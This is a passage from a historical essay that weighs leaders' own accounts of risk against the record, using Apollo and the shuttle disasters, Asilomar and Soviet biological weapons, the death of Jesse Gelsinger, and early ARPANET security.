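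A small change in assumptions separates the two figures for success. If each of 100 steps has a 98.8 per cent chance of going well, the whole mission has a 30 per cent chance. If each step has a 97 per cent chance, the mission's chance falls to 5 per cent. A slightly more pessimistic analyst using Shea's method could have reached the figure in the story. A mission can also fail without killing anyone, as Apollo 13 did when it came home without landing on the Moon.

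A third estimate contradicts Shea's account. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, quotes a claim that Shea's own team expected 30 astronauts to die before three returned safely. That would mean losing about ten crews out of eleven, whereas Shea remembered a risk of about one in a hundred. He may have forgotten a much worse estimate, or someone may have exaggerated the story.

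NASA attempted seven landings and completed six. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the odds of doing at least that well were about one in ten million. With Shea's 30 per cent, they were still only about one in 260. Either the estimates were too pessimistic or engineers made the spacecraft much safer after seeing them. Jones prefers the second explanation and thinks the early fear of failure made people careful. But he also reports a belief at NASA that standard failure rates were too pessimistic, which would have given officials a more respectable reason than public relations to distrust the method.

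Shea had his own objection to demanding statistical proof. One NASA adviser wanted to be 95 per cent sure that the Moon rocket was at least 90 per cent reliable before putting anyone on it. That takes N launches in a row without a failure, where

0.9ᴺ = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

Shea misremembered N as 48. It is just over 28, so 29 launches would be enough. At one launch every three months, testing would take about seven years rather than twelve. His argument still holds, because seven years was far too long to meet President Kennedy's deadline of landing by 1970. Shea said NASA had to rely on engineering confidence and "a little wishing and lucking and hoping".

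The same arithmetic shows how little the earlier oxygen tests had proved. Mueller told Congress after the fire that Mercury and Gemini had shown a cabin fire to be a remote possibility. Time's *Locking the Fire Doors* reported Seamans's admission that alertness to fire "had been dulled" by years of success. NASA had carried out the same rehearsal before each of the 16 crewed Mercury and Gemini flights. Even if each rehearsal had carried a one in ten chance of fire, there would have been a 19 per cent chance of getting through all 16 without one. Shea understood this reasoning about rockets but doesn't seem to have applied it to the cabin.

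### Challenger

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where a rubber O-ring was supposed to form a seal. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate.

One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The engineers' figure implied about a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one shuttle by then, nearly 900 times the chance of about 1 in 4,000 implied by the managers' figure.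 Shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost.

In his appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman accused management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". Just before that, in words people quote less often, he allowed that the exaggeration might have been "for internal or external consumption", which left open whether the managers believed their own figures.

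Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made *Challenger*'s boosters, warned of the danger the evening before the launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and they argued in a telephone conference that cold would stiffen the O-rings. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Cape, refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it instead.

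McDonald told the commission about the argument within weeks and published a memoir in 2009. He had a strong interest in being remembered as the man who said no. But the charts the engineers sent NASA that night survive, and readers can compare his book with his 1986 testimony, so his account is better supported than John Dean's memory of warning Nixon. Mulloy agreed that the engineers had objected, but maintained that their data did not show a clear link between cold and seal damage, and that he had been questioning a weak argument rather than pressing for a launch. In a 2020 documentary series, he accepted blame but said he felt no guilt.

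The two men disagreed mainly about what Mulloy's objections meant to the people listening. The commission came closer to McDonald's view, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds at NASA's urging in order to accommodate an important customer. Mulloy did not pass the objection on to the officials above him who gave final approval for the launch, so they did not hear about the risk that had been raised with him.

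### Gradual drift or a deliberate gamble

The seals had been showing damage for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" to explain how competent people could keep launching with them. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, study it, decide that the seal still has enough margin, and approve the next flight. The shuttle returns safely, so that amount of damage comes to seem normal. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the last flight's rather than with the original design. Each step looks reasonable to the people taking it, and nobody has to break a rule.

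Feynman objected to one form of this reasoning. Some people at NASA said there was a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through an O-ring. He answered that the rings were not designed to burn at all, so any burning was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

NASA's managers discussed the damaged seals in formal reviews before each flight and recorded why they thought the damage acceptable. People who think they are taking an indefensible risk usually avoid writing it down. The records therefore support Vaughan's account over that of NASA's critics, who have suggested that managers knew they were gambling with the crew's lives and launched to protect the schedule.

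Her explanation works less well for the final evening, when engineers explicitly advised against launching and anyone could see that something had changed without studying years of flight records. It also does not easily account for how NASA handled booster failure rates. Jones describes a contractor's study that found solid-fuel boosters had failed about 1 in 40 times. The NASA sponsor decided to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers found "no quantitative justification at all" for this decision.

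The study also weakens Jones's larger argument that the shuttle accidents happened because NASA had given up risk analysis during Apollo. Someone did analyse the shuttle's risk, but NASA changed the result. Jones is more convincing about the shuttle's design. To save money and weight, NASA put the crew beside the fuel tank instead of above it and gave them no way to escape during launch. Managers also promised far more flights than they could deliver. One subordinate recalled, "We had to argue that [the shuttle] was cheaper," because otherwise the programme might be cancelled. This is good evidence that NASA knowingly exaggerated the savings, but it doesn't prove that anyone did the same with safety. Still, people who needed the shuttle to look cheap had a reason not to examine its dangers too closely.

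The evidence points to drift over the years before *Challenger*, followed by a decision the night before the launch to override a specific warning. No known document records a manager saying that he expected to lose the shuttle.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Two weeks later hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. The investigation board criticised NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" and concluded that the failings that led to the *Challenger* disaster had never been fixed.

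While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, began asking about getting the pictures, but the head of the mission management team had the request stopped. Hale later wrote to colleagues that he had the information and the opportunity but failed to use them, and that he was guilty of allowing *Columbia* to crash. He failed to insist, but the board's report shows that he did more than most of the managers around him. Like Einstein, who blamed himself for recommending atomic bombs, Hale probably took on more than his share of the fault.

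Ten years after the accident, Hale wrote that a senior colleague had told him during the flight that nothing could be done about damage to the heat shield, so it might be better not to know. The colleague had died by then, and nobody else seems to have recorded the remark. If Hale remembered it accurately, at least one person in authority had thought about the danger and preferred not to look. The assumption that nothing could be done was unexamined until the board asked NASA to study it. The board concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had discovered the damage early enough.

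### When a leader sincerely never saw the risk

The Apollo managers were probably as blind to the danger on the pad as Low said. Before the rehearsal, Grissom asked Shea to sit in the cabin with the crew and see the problems for himself. Shea considered it but declined because he couldn't be given a communications line. Donald Slayton, who was in charge of the astronauts, also thought of joining them. Neither man would have considered it if he had thought the cabin was a serious fire hazard. Their willingness to consider it is better evidence of what they believed than anything they said after the accident.

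But a leader can be sincere and still have neglected a risk. Shea was in charge of the spacecraft, had a warning from Paige, and could have asked someone to burn a piece of Velcro at the pressure used on the pad. He didn't think of this test, so he didn't knowingly endanger the crew, but his oversight doesn't mean the danger was unforeseeable.

Such a leader may also have relied on the same mistake when carefully weighing other risks. The Senate committee found that NASA had decided against a quick-opening hatch, which might have come open in space, and against a fire extinguisher, whose fumes might have harmed the crew. Both decisions depended partly on the belief that engineers could remove every source of ignition. A memoir could fairly present these choices as careful judgement, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that they had left three men unable to escape.

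A reader looking for a danger that the leaders never noticed has to turn to people who worked on the hardware or wrote about it. At North American, that person was Hendel, who published his warning about the launch pad two years before the company delivered the spacecraft.

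## Finding what was left off the agenda in biotechnology

Nobody at NASA connected Hendel's published warning with the launch pad. In other cases, leaders notice a danger and decide not to discuss it. They can later describe every discussion accurately and still make the programme sound more thoroughly examined than it was. The biologists who first spliced genes wrote at length about what had worried them, and some also explained why they had left other worries off the agenda.

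### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes and joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in this DNA can copy it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the added gene encodes. Drug companies now produce insulin this way.

Paul Berg had joined DNA from another source to DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that colleagues persuaded him to hold off on further work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. Many of those taking up this research were biochemists, who treated viruses as chemical reagents and did not take a microbiologist's precautions.

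In the summer of 1973 Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Dieter Söll of Yale wrote to the National Academy of Sciences after a conference they had chaired. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* quotes their warning that hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". The academy asked Berg to head a committee, which in July 1974 publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments with DNA from tumour viruses. The committee also asked them to think hard before putting animal DNA into bacteria. Berg still described three kinds of risky experiment when Discover interviewed him at 78.

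About 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Most were scientists, and 16 were journalists, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). They agreed to resume work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The NIH turned the agreement into official guidelines the next year.

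### A deliberate omission

Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had feared harmless microbes might become dangerous if they acquired genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer. This closely matches the 1974 letter, so their memory on this point is largely accurate. The leaders raised the danger that altered organisms would escape, and they acted on it even though doing so somewhat hindered their own research.

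Critics often complained that the meeting ignored the ethical and legal side of engineering plants, animals and people. Berg and Singer replied just as directly that the omission was "deliberate", partly because time was short and partly because such applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". The record from the time supports them. David Baltimore, another organiser, said in his opening remarks that the meeting would not deal with altering people or with biological warfare, although he recognised that the technique could be powerful in war.

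Of the two reasons Berg and Singer gave in 1995, the shortage of time is more convincing. Three days was a short time to agree on safety rules, and a wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement. The claim that the applications were too remote is harder to accept, because the same article says that scientists at the time expected useful products sooner than they arrived. Those products were mostly drugs, so Berg and Singer could fairly answer that engineering people seemed much further off. But Distillations reports that two of their colleagues, Berg's former graduate student Janet Mertz and the biologist Ethan Signer, were concerned about eugenics and the engineering of people before the meeting.

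Berg and Singer's reply does not mention weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives the usual explanation, that people thought the treaty banning biological weapons had largely settled the matter. Governments had signed it in 1972, and it came into force a month after Asilomar. The organisers could not have known that the Soviet Union was breaking it, but anyone who read it could see that it provided for no inspections. Biological weapons and the alteration of humans therefore both belong under "raised and set aside".

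### The patent application

A few weeks before the meeting, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on a basic gene-splicing method. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) says Berg was horrified. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 call for a pause. If the news had come out, people might have concluded that the scientists wanted rules of any kind so that they could get back to work and make money. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) says that an organiser who was not one of the inventors kept quiet for this reason, and Cobb's account makes clear that this was Berg.

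Berg didn't disclose the patent application because he expected that doing so would lead to the wrong decision, just as Compton didn't tell his university's president about the reactor. Berg had no share in the patent, and his silence does not suggest that he wanted to profit from it. But the participants could not ask whether money was affecting the timetable, because they didn't know about the application. In their 1995 article, Berg and Singer discuss the growing ties between universities and industry and defend patents as necessary to attract investment, but they do not mention the application.

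Readers can look for Berg's own version in Berg (2000), *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry*, an oral history recorded in 1997 that covers both the 1975 conference and a smaller one he organised at Asilomar in 1973. By 1997 he had helped found a biotechnology company, so he had more reason than in 1975 to see commerce as harmless.

### Did the agenda protect scientists' self-rule?

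The historian Charles Weiner wrote that Asilomar dealt with the safety of the new tools and so with "the means, not the ends". He is quoted by GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic engineering. Scientists are the obvious experts on whether a bacterium will escape, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should alter human embryos. By confining the meeting to safety, the organisers kept the decision among scientists like themselves.

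There is some evidence that the participants at Asilomar wanted to avoid government regulation. Cobb says they accepted restrictions because they feared the government would otherwise impose harsher ones, and Berg and Singer list the absence of restrictive national laws among the good results. But Berg had stopped his own experiment before anyone was threatening to regulate it, which is hard to explain unless he was worried about safety. Alexander Capron, a law professor who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that dangers were the reason for the meeting, but that most people there were more excited about the research they would soon be doing. He was speaking fifty years later, but as a lawyer he had no experiments of his own to defend.

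Scientists' self-regulation was also less secure than the story of Asilomar suggests. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research while a panel of residents reviewed it, and members of Congress drafted bills to control it. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking up, he said it had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again". By 1995 the bills had failed, and millions of experiments had caused no known injury to the public. He and Singer wrote that year that scientists had benefited from being forthright, in an article that gives little sign of his earlier doubts.

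Recent anniversary writing is more critical. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". This is hard to test because people have many reasons to distrust scientists. A second Asilomar meeting, held in February 2025, allows a more direct comparison with the first. Its 300 participants, who included social scientists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, discussed weapons, artificial intelligence and who should control the technology. They published 27 statements called entreaties, each of which needed support from only a tenth of them.

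Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that in 1975 the scientists made a promise, which the NIH could turn into rules, whereas an entreaty asks somebody else to act. This partly supports Berg and Singer's defence of a narrow agenda, but it does not explain why nobody arranged a second meeting on the postponed subjects.

The 2025 meeting had gaps too. Cobb, who was there, lists the genetic alteration of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The organisers had explicitly raised the virus experiments, but the participants talked about other things. So a topic can be left out without anyone excluding it, and a historian should look for evidence of a decision, such as Baltimore's opening remarks, before calling an omission deliberate.

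### Inside the Soviet programme

While the biologists treated weapons as a settled matter, the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to make them with the new techniques. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed as civilian.

Two of the programme's managers later published memoirs. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who helped plan the genetic research, published his in Russian in 1995 and in English in 2003, as *Biowarrior*. Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief. He moved to the United States in 1992 and published *Biohazard* with a journalist in 1999.

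Domaradskij worked on making disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, deliberately pursuing one of the outcomes that Berg's committee had wanted to stop from happening by accident. In his memoir he complains mostly about secrecy, wasted money and a military director with whom he quarrelled. Alibek says he feared falling behind the Americans, and that he believed they had a secret programme until he toured their abandoned sites in late 1991. He may well have believed it, since his superiors told him so and he could not check, but it is also the best excuse available to him. Neither man describes the leaders ever meeting to consider whether the weapons should exist.

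Readers have more than two memoirs to rely on. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade interviewing roughly a dozen former Soviet scientists for their history of the programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Those scientists also had reputations to protect, but they held different jobs and would not all have gained from the same version of events.

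### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the south of the city. By the time American scientists could investigate in 1992, most of the hospital records had disappeared or been taken by the KGB, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *Anthrax*. The scientists worked instead from gravestones, interviews with families, and tissue samples that local pathologists had kept.

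*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, as the Soviet government claimed, the victims would have been scattered wherever it was sold. A straight line suggests wind, and on Monday 2 April the wind had blown in that direction. The study carries extra weight because Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, had found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, and had to change his mind in public.

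Alibek's account agrees with the map on the main point. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, but he had not worked at Sverdlovsk and was repeating what colleagues had told him. *Biohazard* dates the mistake to the last Friday in March, three days too early to match the wind. Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* says that the field study and Alibek together revealed a faulty filter. The field study shows only where the spores came from and when, so the filter explanation, though plausible, rests on testimony.

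Alibek also said that if the wind had been blowing towards the city, hundreds of thousands of people might have died. Even 200,000 deaths would have been about one in six of Sverdlovsk's roughly 1.2 million inhabitants, and some 3,000 times the number who died. If the cloud had passed over ten times as many people, simple scaling suggests fewer than a thousand would have died. His figure would require a much larger release than the actual one.

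Other specialists have been more sceptical of some of his other claims, such as that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses. No laboratory record that would settle the question has become public. In 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that he had warned officials about such threats while companies connected with him were receiving millions of dollars in federal money for defences against them. He therefore had an interest in making the danger sound large, whereas most of the leaders discussed so far gained by making it sound small. Other witnesses do, however, confirm the existence and size of Biopreparat.

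### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy, one of the human uses that Asilomar had postponed, reached patients in 1990. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). He had a mild form of a disorder in which the liver lacks an enzyme for clearing ammonia from the body. Patients like him can partly control it with a low-protein diet and drugs, according to Steinbrook's textbook chapter on the case.

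The researchers put a working copy of the gene into a weakened cold virus, their vector, and infused it into the liver. They were testing whether this was safe, not trying to cure anyone. They planned six groups of three volunteers and raised the dose about threefold each time, so the last group would get about 300 times the first group's dose. Gelsinger, the second person in the last group, died 98 hours after his infusion.

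James Wilson directed Penn's gene therapy institute and was the trial's sponsor, which made him legally responsible for it. That December he told a federal advisory committee that human error by his team had not caused the death, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers admit lapses in gene study* (1999). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later accused him of having "repeatedly and deliberately violated federal regulations" in its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). He and Penn settled with the government in 2005 without admitting the allegations.

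His fullest account came four years later. Wilson (2009), in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, calls the failures "inexcusable" and accepts "full responsibility" for them. He did not volunteer these apparent admissions against interest. The University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005) prints the terms of the settlement, which obliged him to write an article on the lessons of the study. Wilson puts it more gently, saying the idea "emerged during discussions with the government". The published terms did not specify which lessons he had to draw, and he chose four: follow the protocol, report early, avoid conflicts of interest, and consider bringing an outsider into the consent process.

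| Subject | What the FDA alleged in 2002 | What Wilson wrote in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | He did not halt the study after severe liver reactions, as the protocol required | Mentions it only in a list of allegations |
| Ammonia in the blood | 114 and 91 micromoles shortly before infusion, when the limit was 70 | Levels "fluctuated around" the limit, and the protocol was unclear |
| Order of volunteers | He had agreed that a man would only be third in a group, then enrolled one second | Says Gelsinger was second but does not mention the agreement |
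| Sick monkeys | He did not warn later volunteers | He should have reported the results, and the decision was his |
| Reports to ethics boards | They were "misleading and inaccurate" about side effects | Admits failing to report some protocol changes, but says nobody meant to mislead |

The FDA blacked out the volunteers' names, but the details in the second and third rows match what Wilson and others say about Gelsinger.

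### Failures Wilson accepts and failures he softens

Wilson is most candid about his group's monkey experiments. In 1998, in a separate cancer project, the group gave monkeys high doses of several vectors, and some died. His team discussed the results, decided they added nothing new, and planned to put them in a later annual report. He concedes that this was wrong and that group meetings may have weakened everyone's sense of personal responsibility. The team had discussed and accepted the risk, but nobody had raised it with the regulators or volunteers.

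Even here his description is milder than the FDA's, though both may be describing the same monkey. He writes that the animals given the vector used in the trial survived, with small bleeding spots on the skin and temporary laboratory abnormalities. The FDA says that one of them developed a potentially fatal clotting disorder within two days.

He also says that investigators criticised the "original consent documents" for not disclosing that monkeys had died in the earlier research. His wording suggests that the team had never included this. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, by the law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010), cites a 1995 version of the form that disclosed monkey deaths. The disclosure had been removed by the time Gelsinger signed, which is a more serious failure than not thinking to include it. Her documents came from a whistleblower through the family's lawyers, so somebody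 chose which ones to pass on, but a dated form is much better evidence than either side's memory.

On ammonia, Wilson blames the protocol's wording, which he says did not specify when a volunteer's level had to be below the limit. Yet the FDA faulted him for not testing other volunteers three days and one day before infusion, as the protocol required. The protocol might have fixed the days for the tests without saying that those results decided who could take part. If so, it was ambiguous, but going ahead when both readings were too high was an odd way to resolve the ambiguity. Wilson mentions that the limit had earlier risen from 50 to 70, but not the FDA's complaint that he left this change out of the list he gave the ethics board.

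He says least about the stopping rule, which matters more than any of this. The protocol required a halt if a single volunteer had a severe reaction. In one volunteer, two liver enzymes rose to 5.5 and 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. A halt might have been temporary. The FDA also knew about at least one severe reaction, because it responded by asking for an extra volunteer in that group. In the notice it wrote after a death, the FDA says little about its own part in letting the trial continue.

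Wilson writes in 2009 that the first five groups had passed "without serious adverse events". Regulators use that phrase in a technical sense, so it may be defensible. But Fretwell Wilson quotes the *Washington Post* reporters who read a similar statement back to him in 1999. They recalled that he cleared his throat and suggested they had better say there had been no "life-threatening" events. So by 2009 he had known for ten years that the broader wording could mislead.

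### Whether anyone could have foreseen the reaction

Wilson maintains that nobody could have predicted the immune reaction that killed Gelsinger. The trial's highest dose was 17 times lower than the one that had badly harmed monkeys in the early tests, and he thought the true safety margin was 100 to 1,000 times because the trial used an improved vector. The improvement changed the virus's genes but not its outer shell, which his later research suggested had caused the reaction. Most of the extra margin was therefore irrelevant to this danger. He could not have known that for certain in 1999, but he could have asked whether the shell alone was harmful.

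Wilson now suspects that antibodies from an earlier infection made the reaction worse. The protocol excluded people with antibody levels of 1,280 or more, which would not have ruled out Gelsinger, whose level was 80. But the ammonia limit and the agreed order of volunteers, if followed, would each have kept him from receiving the infusion when he did. Wilson's 1999 statement that human error did not cause the death may be biologically correct but still misleading.

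In an interview for Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), he said that he would not have gone ahead if he had known then what he knew now. He advised researchers to ask whether the worst case, rather than the likely one, would be acceptable. This advice is useful, but it moves attention from the rules he broke to a question few people in the field were asking.

### The money

Wilson had founded Genovo, a gene therapy company that paid for research in his laboratory. He writes that he first thought the charge of a conflict of interest was unfounded, because Genovo had not sponsored the trial and the disease was too rare to be profitable. He then concedes that a success could have raised the company's value, and that he cannot rule out that this influenced his decisions. This is much more candid than the self-serving explanations common in company reports. He also describes the restrictions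 Penn placed on him, including a 30 per cent limit on his shareholding.

Wilson gives no figure for what the shares were worth. Fretwell Wilson reports that the *Wall Street Journal* put their value at $13.5 million, and that Penn's own documents implied $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the arrangement. Wilson says he made far less than the newspaper's figure. According to the *Post* reporters, he twice told them that his company had no interest in the experiment, and later called this a miscommunication. But the last part of the volunteers' consent form, which he quotes in a footnote, stated that he, Penn and Genovo all had a financial interest in the experiment's success.

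Much of his discussion is about how such interests look, and he concludes that nobody can manage "perceptions of conflicts of interest" in a closely watched trial, especially after a tragedy. That is probably true, but a reader would also want to know whether the money affected the decision to continue after the liver reactions, and he never discusses the two together. On the tenth anniversary of the death, Gelsinger's father wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that he still did not know who was responsible or whether anyone could have saved his son, and he called on Penn and the FDA to release their records.

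## Judging early computing leaders by what was known then

Wilson had agreed to written rules before his trial began, so a reader can compare what he did with what he had promised. The people who built the first computer networks had no such rules. A danger that is enormous now may have been small, or of a different kind, when they made their design choices, and this matters when judging the common criticism that they never thought about security.

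The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), part of the US Defense Department, built the ARPANET from 1969 to connect computers at universities and laboratories. Lawrence Roberts ran the project. In 1973 Cerf and Kahn began designing TCP/IP, the rules that later allowed the ARPANET to connect to other networks. David Clark of MIT led the technical work on the Internet for much of the 1980s.

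### How the designers explain it

In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (1990), Cerf said that when he moved to DARPA in 1976 to manage its network projects, "the single-minded goal was to get the Internet system up and running". He knew of network security, because it was one of those projects and he had already advised on it while teaching at Stanford. He didn't mention break-ins or encryption, but the interviewer, Judy O'Neill, didn't ask about them.

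In a later interview, eWeek's 2014 *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future*, Vint Cerf recalled that the network "started out as a bunch of geeks" and that its designers expected each computer to defend itself. In The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*, he said data in transit was left unprotected partly out of expediency, because he had already been working on the design for five years. He has also said that he helped the National Security Agency design a secure version of the network in the 1970s, but couldn't share the technology with his colleagues because it was classified.

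Clark told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that the designers did think about security. He said they knew there were untrustworthy people out there and thought they could exclude them.

Kahn's interviews are a poor check on Cerf's. O'Neill recorded *Robert E. Kahn Interview* (1990) on the same day and in the same town as her interview with Cerf, and Kahn was in the room for part of Cerf's interview, where he joined in to reminisce about a text editor. Cerf was the interviewer for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Kahn* (2006). If the two men agree, then, the second account adds little support to the first.

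The most revealing story about Roberts is secondhand. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that ARPA's deputy director, Stephen Lukasik, took Roberts a paper warning about the security of shared computers. The team begged Lukasik not to add a security requirement. They said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers fifty miles. Kaplan was writing nearly fifty years later and the comparison sounds polished, but documents from the time confirm that Roberts knew about the problem.

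### What Willis Ware warned about

Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military, presented the paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967), at a conference in Atlantic City two and a half years before the ARPANET carried its first message. He was writing about a single large computer that many people used from distant terminals. He warned that foreign agents might want its military secrets and that companies might spy on their rivals. Operators, programmers and repairmen could tamper with the machine, and an "ingenious user" could work out how its software was built and quietly change it.

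He also warned that in a civilian system "one cannot exploit the good will of users", who might work for different companies and answer to no common authority. He expected computer networks to become international and wondered whether a foreign government would one day attack one. But he was reasoning about what could happen, and he told his audience that the session would assume the problem existed "at least in principle" without debating whether anyone had yet tried to spy on a shared computer.

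Some defences were already available. In *System Implications of Information Privacy*, presented at the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967) recommended one-time passwords and thought that engineers could match the cost of protection to the amount a customer wanted. ARPA had helped pay for the work described in *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967). Multics was a shared computer system at MIT, and Clark later did his doctoral research on it.

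That October ARPA organised a task force under Ware. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) set out the task force's findings in much more detail. If a system protects files with four-digit codes, for example, a legitimate user can try numbers until one opens somebody else's file. Programmers often build in a "trap-door", a hidden way past the controls, so that they can make changes easily. They mean to close it before the system goes into use, but may not. The task force thought it unwise, for the time being, to let people without security clearances, working over unprotected lines, share a computer with people handling secrets. It also advised that security would cost least if engineers considered it before designing the hardware and software.

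Roberts sat on the task force's steering group and its technical panel. Barry Wessler, also of ARPA, sat on the policy panel. Wessler ran annual retreats for ARPA's graduate students, and Cerf remembered meeting several people at one of them who later worked on the ARPANET. Jerome Saltzer of MIT, another member of the technical panel, later wrote a well-known paper on network design with Clark. So Roberts had studied the problem himself, and other leaders of the network knew people who had studied it closely.

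Not all of them could read the report, though. Officials classified it Confidential because government agencies had taken part and readers might mistake its advice for official policy. Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recalled that it stayed classified for nine years. But in his foreword to the 1979 edition, he wrote that DARPA declassified it on 10 October 1975. RAND took roughly nine years to reissue the report, so he had probably confused the reissue with the declassification. The mistake matters because if the report had been secret until 1979, Cerf's colleagues would have had a good excuse for not reading it, since they had largely settled the design of TCP/IP by then.

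Hindsight bias affects readers of old warnings as well as the people who ignored them. Digital Trends' *This 1970 memo outlined every cybersecurity threat we face today* (2016) narrows the claim in its headline to "most of the weaknesses" in its first paragraph. Ware's task force was trying to keep classified information from leaking out of a shared computer, and it did not describe a program that copies itself between computers.

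### Two high school students

By the end of 1973 the danger had become real. Robert Metcalfe, a young engineer at Xerox, sent the people running the ARPANET a one-page note through Requests for Comments, the series they used for technical proposals. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) reported that in recent weeks people who knew what they were risking had crashed at least two major computers. He added that two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that gave full control of a third.

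He gave three reasons. First, managers were used to protecting a computer by locking the room, and they still allowed passwords such as a first name or a string of adjacent keys. Second, anyone with a terminal and a telephone could dial into a device called a TIP, which connected callers to the network without requiring identification, and people were sharing the phone numbers. Third, there was a "lingering affection for the challenge of breaking someone's system", even though everyone knew it was easy.

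Metcalfe was an insider who had spent part of that year working with Cerf on the new network rules. His note also shows a weakness in the idea that each computer would defend itself. The network's designers were leaving protection to the sites, but many sites still relied on locked doors, which could not keep out people connecting over the network.

| Document | What its author was describing | Attackers he had in mind |
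|---|---|---|
| Ware, 1967 | One shared computer with distant terminals | Foreign agents, industrial spies, dishonest staff, ingenious users |
| Ware, 1970 | The same, holding military secrets | Spies, disloyal insiders, users exceeding their clearance |
| Metcalfe, 1973 | The working ARPANET | Pranksters, telephone cheats, teenagers |
| Clark, 1988 | A network of networks | A wartime enemy who destroys equipment |

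### Clark's list of goals

The last document in the table is the one that critics quote most. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, ranked the aims of the Internet's design, after the basic one of connecting existing networks:

1. Keep communicating when networks or gateways fail.
2. Support several types of service.
3. Accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
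5. Be cost effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Account for the resources people use.

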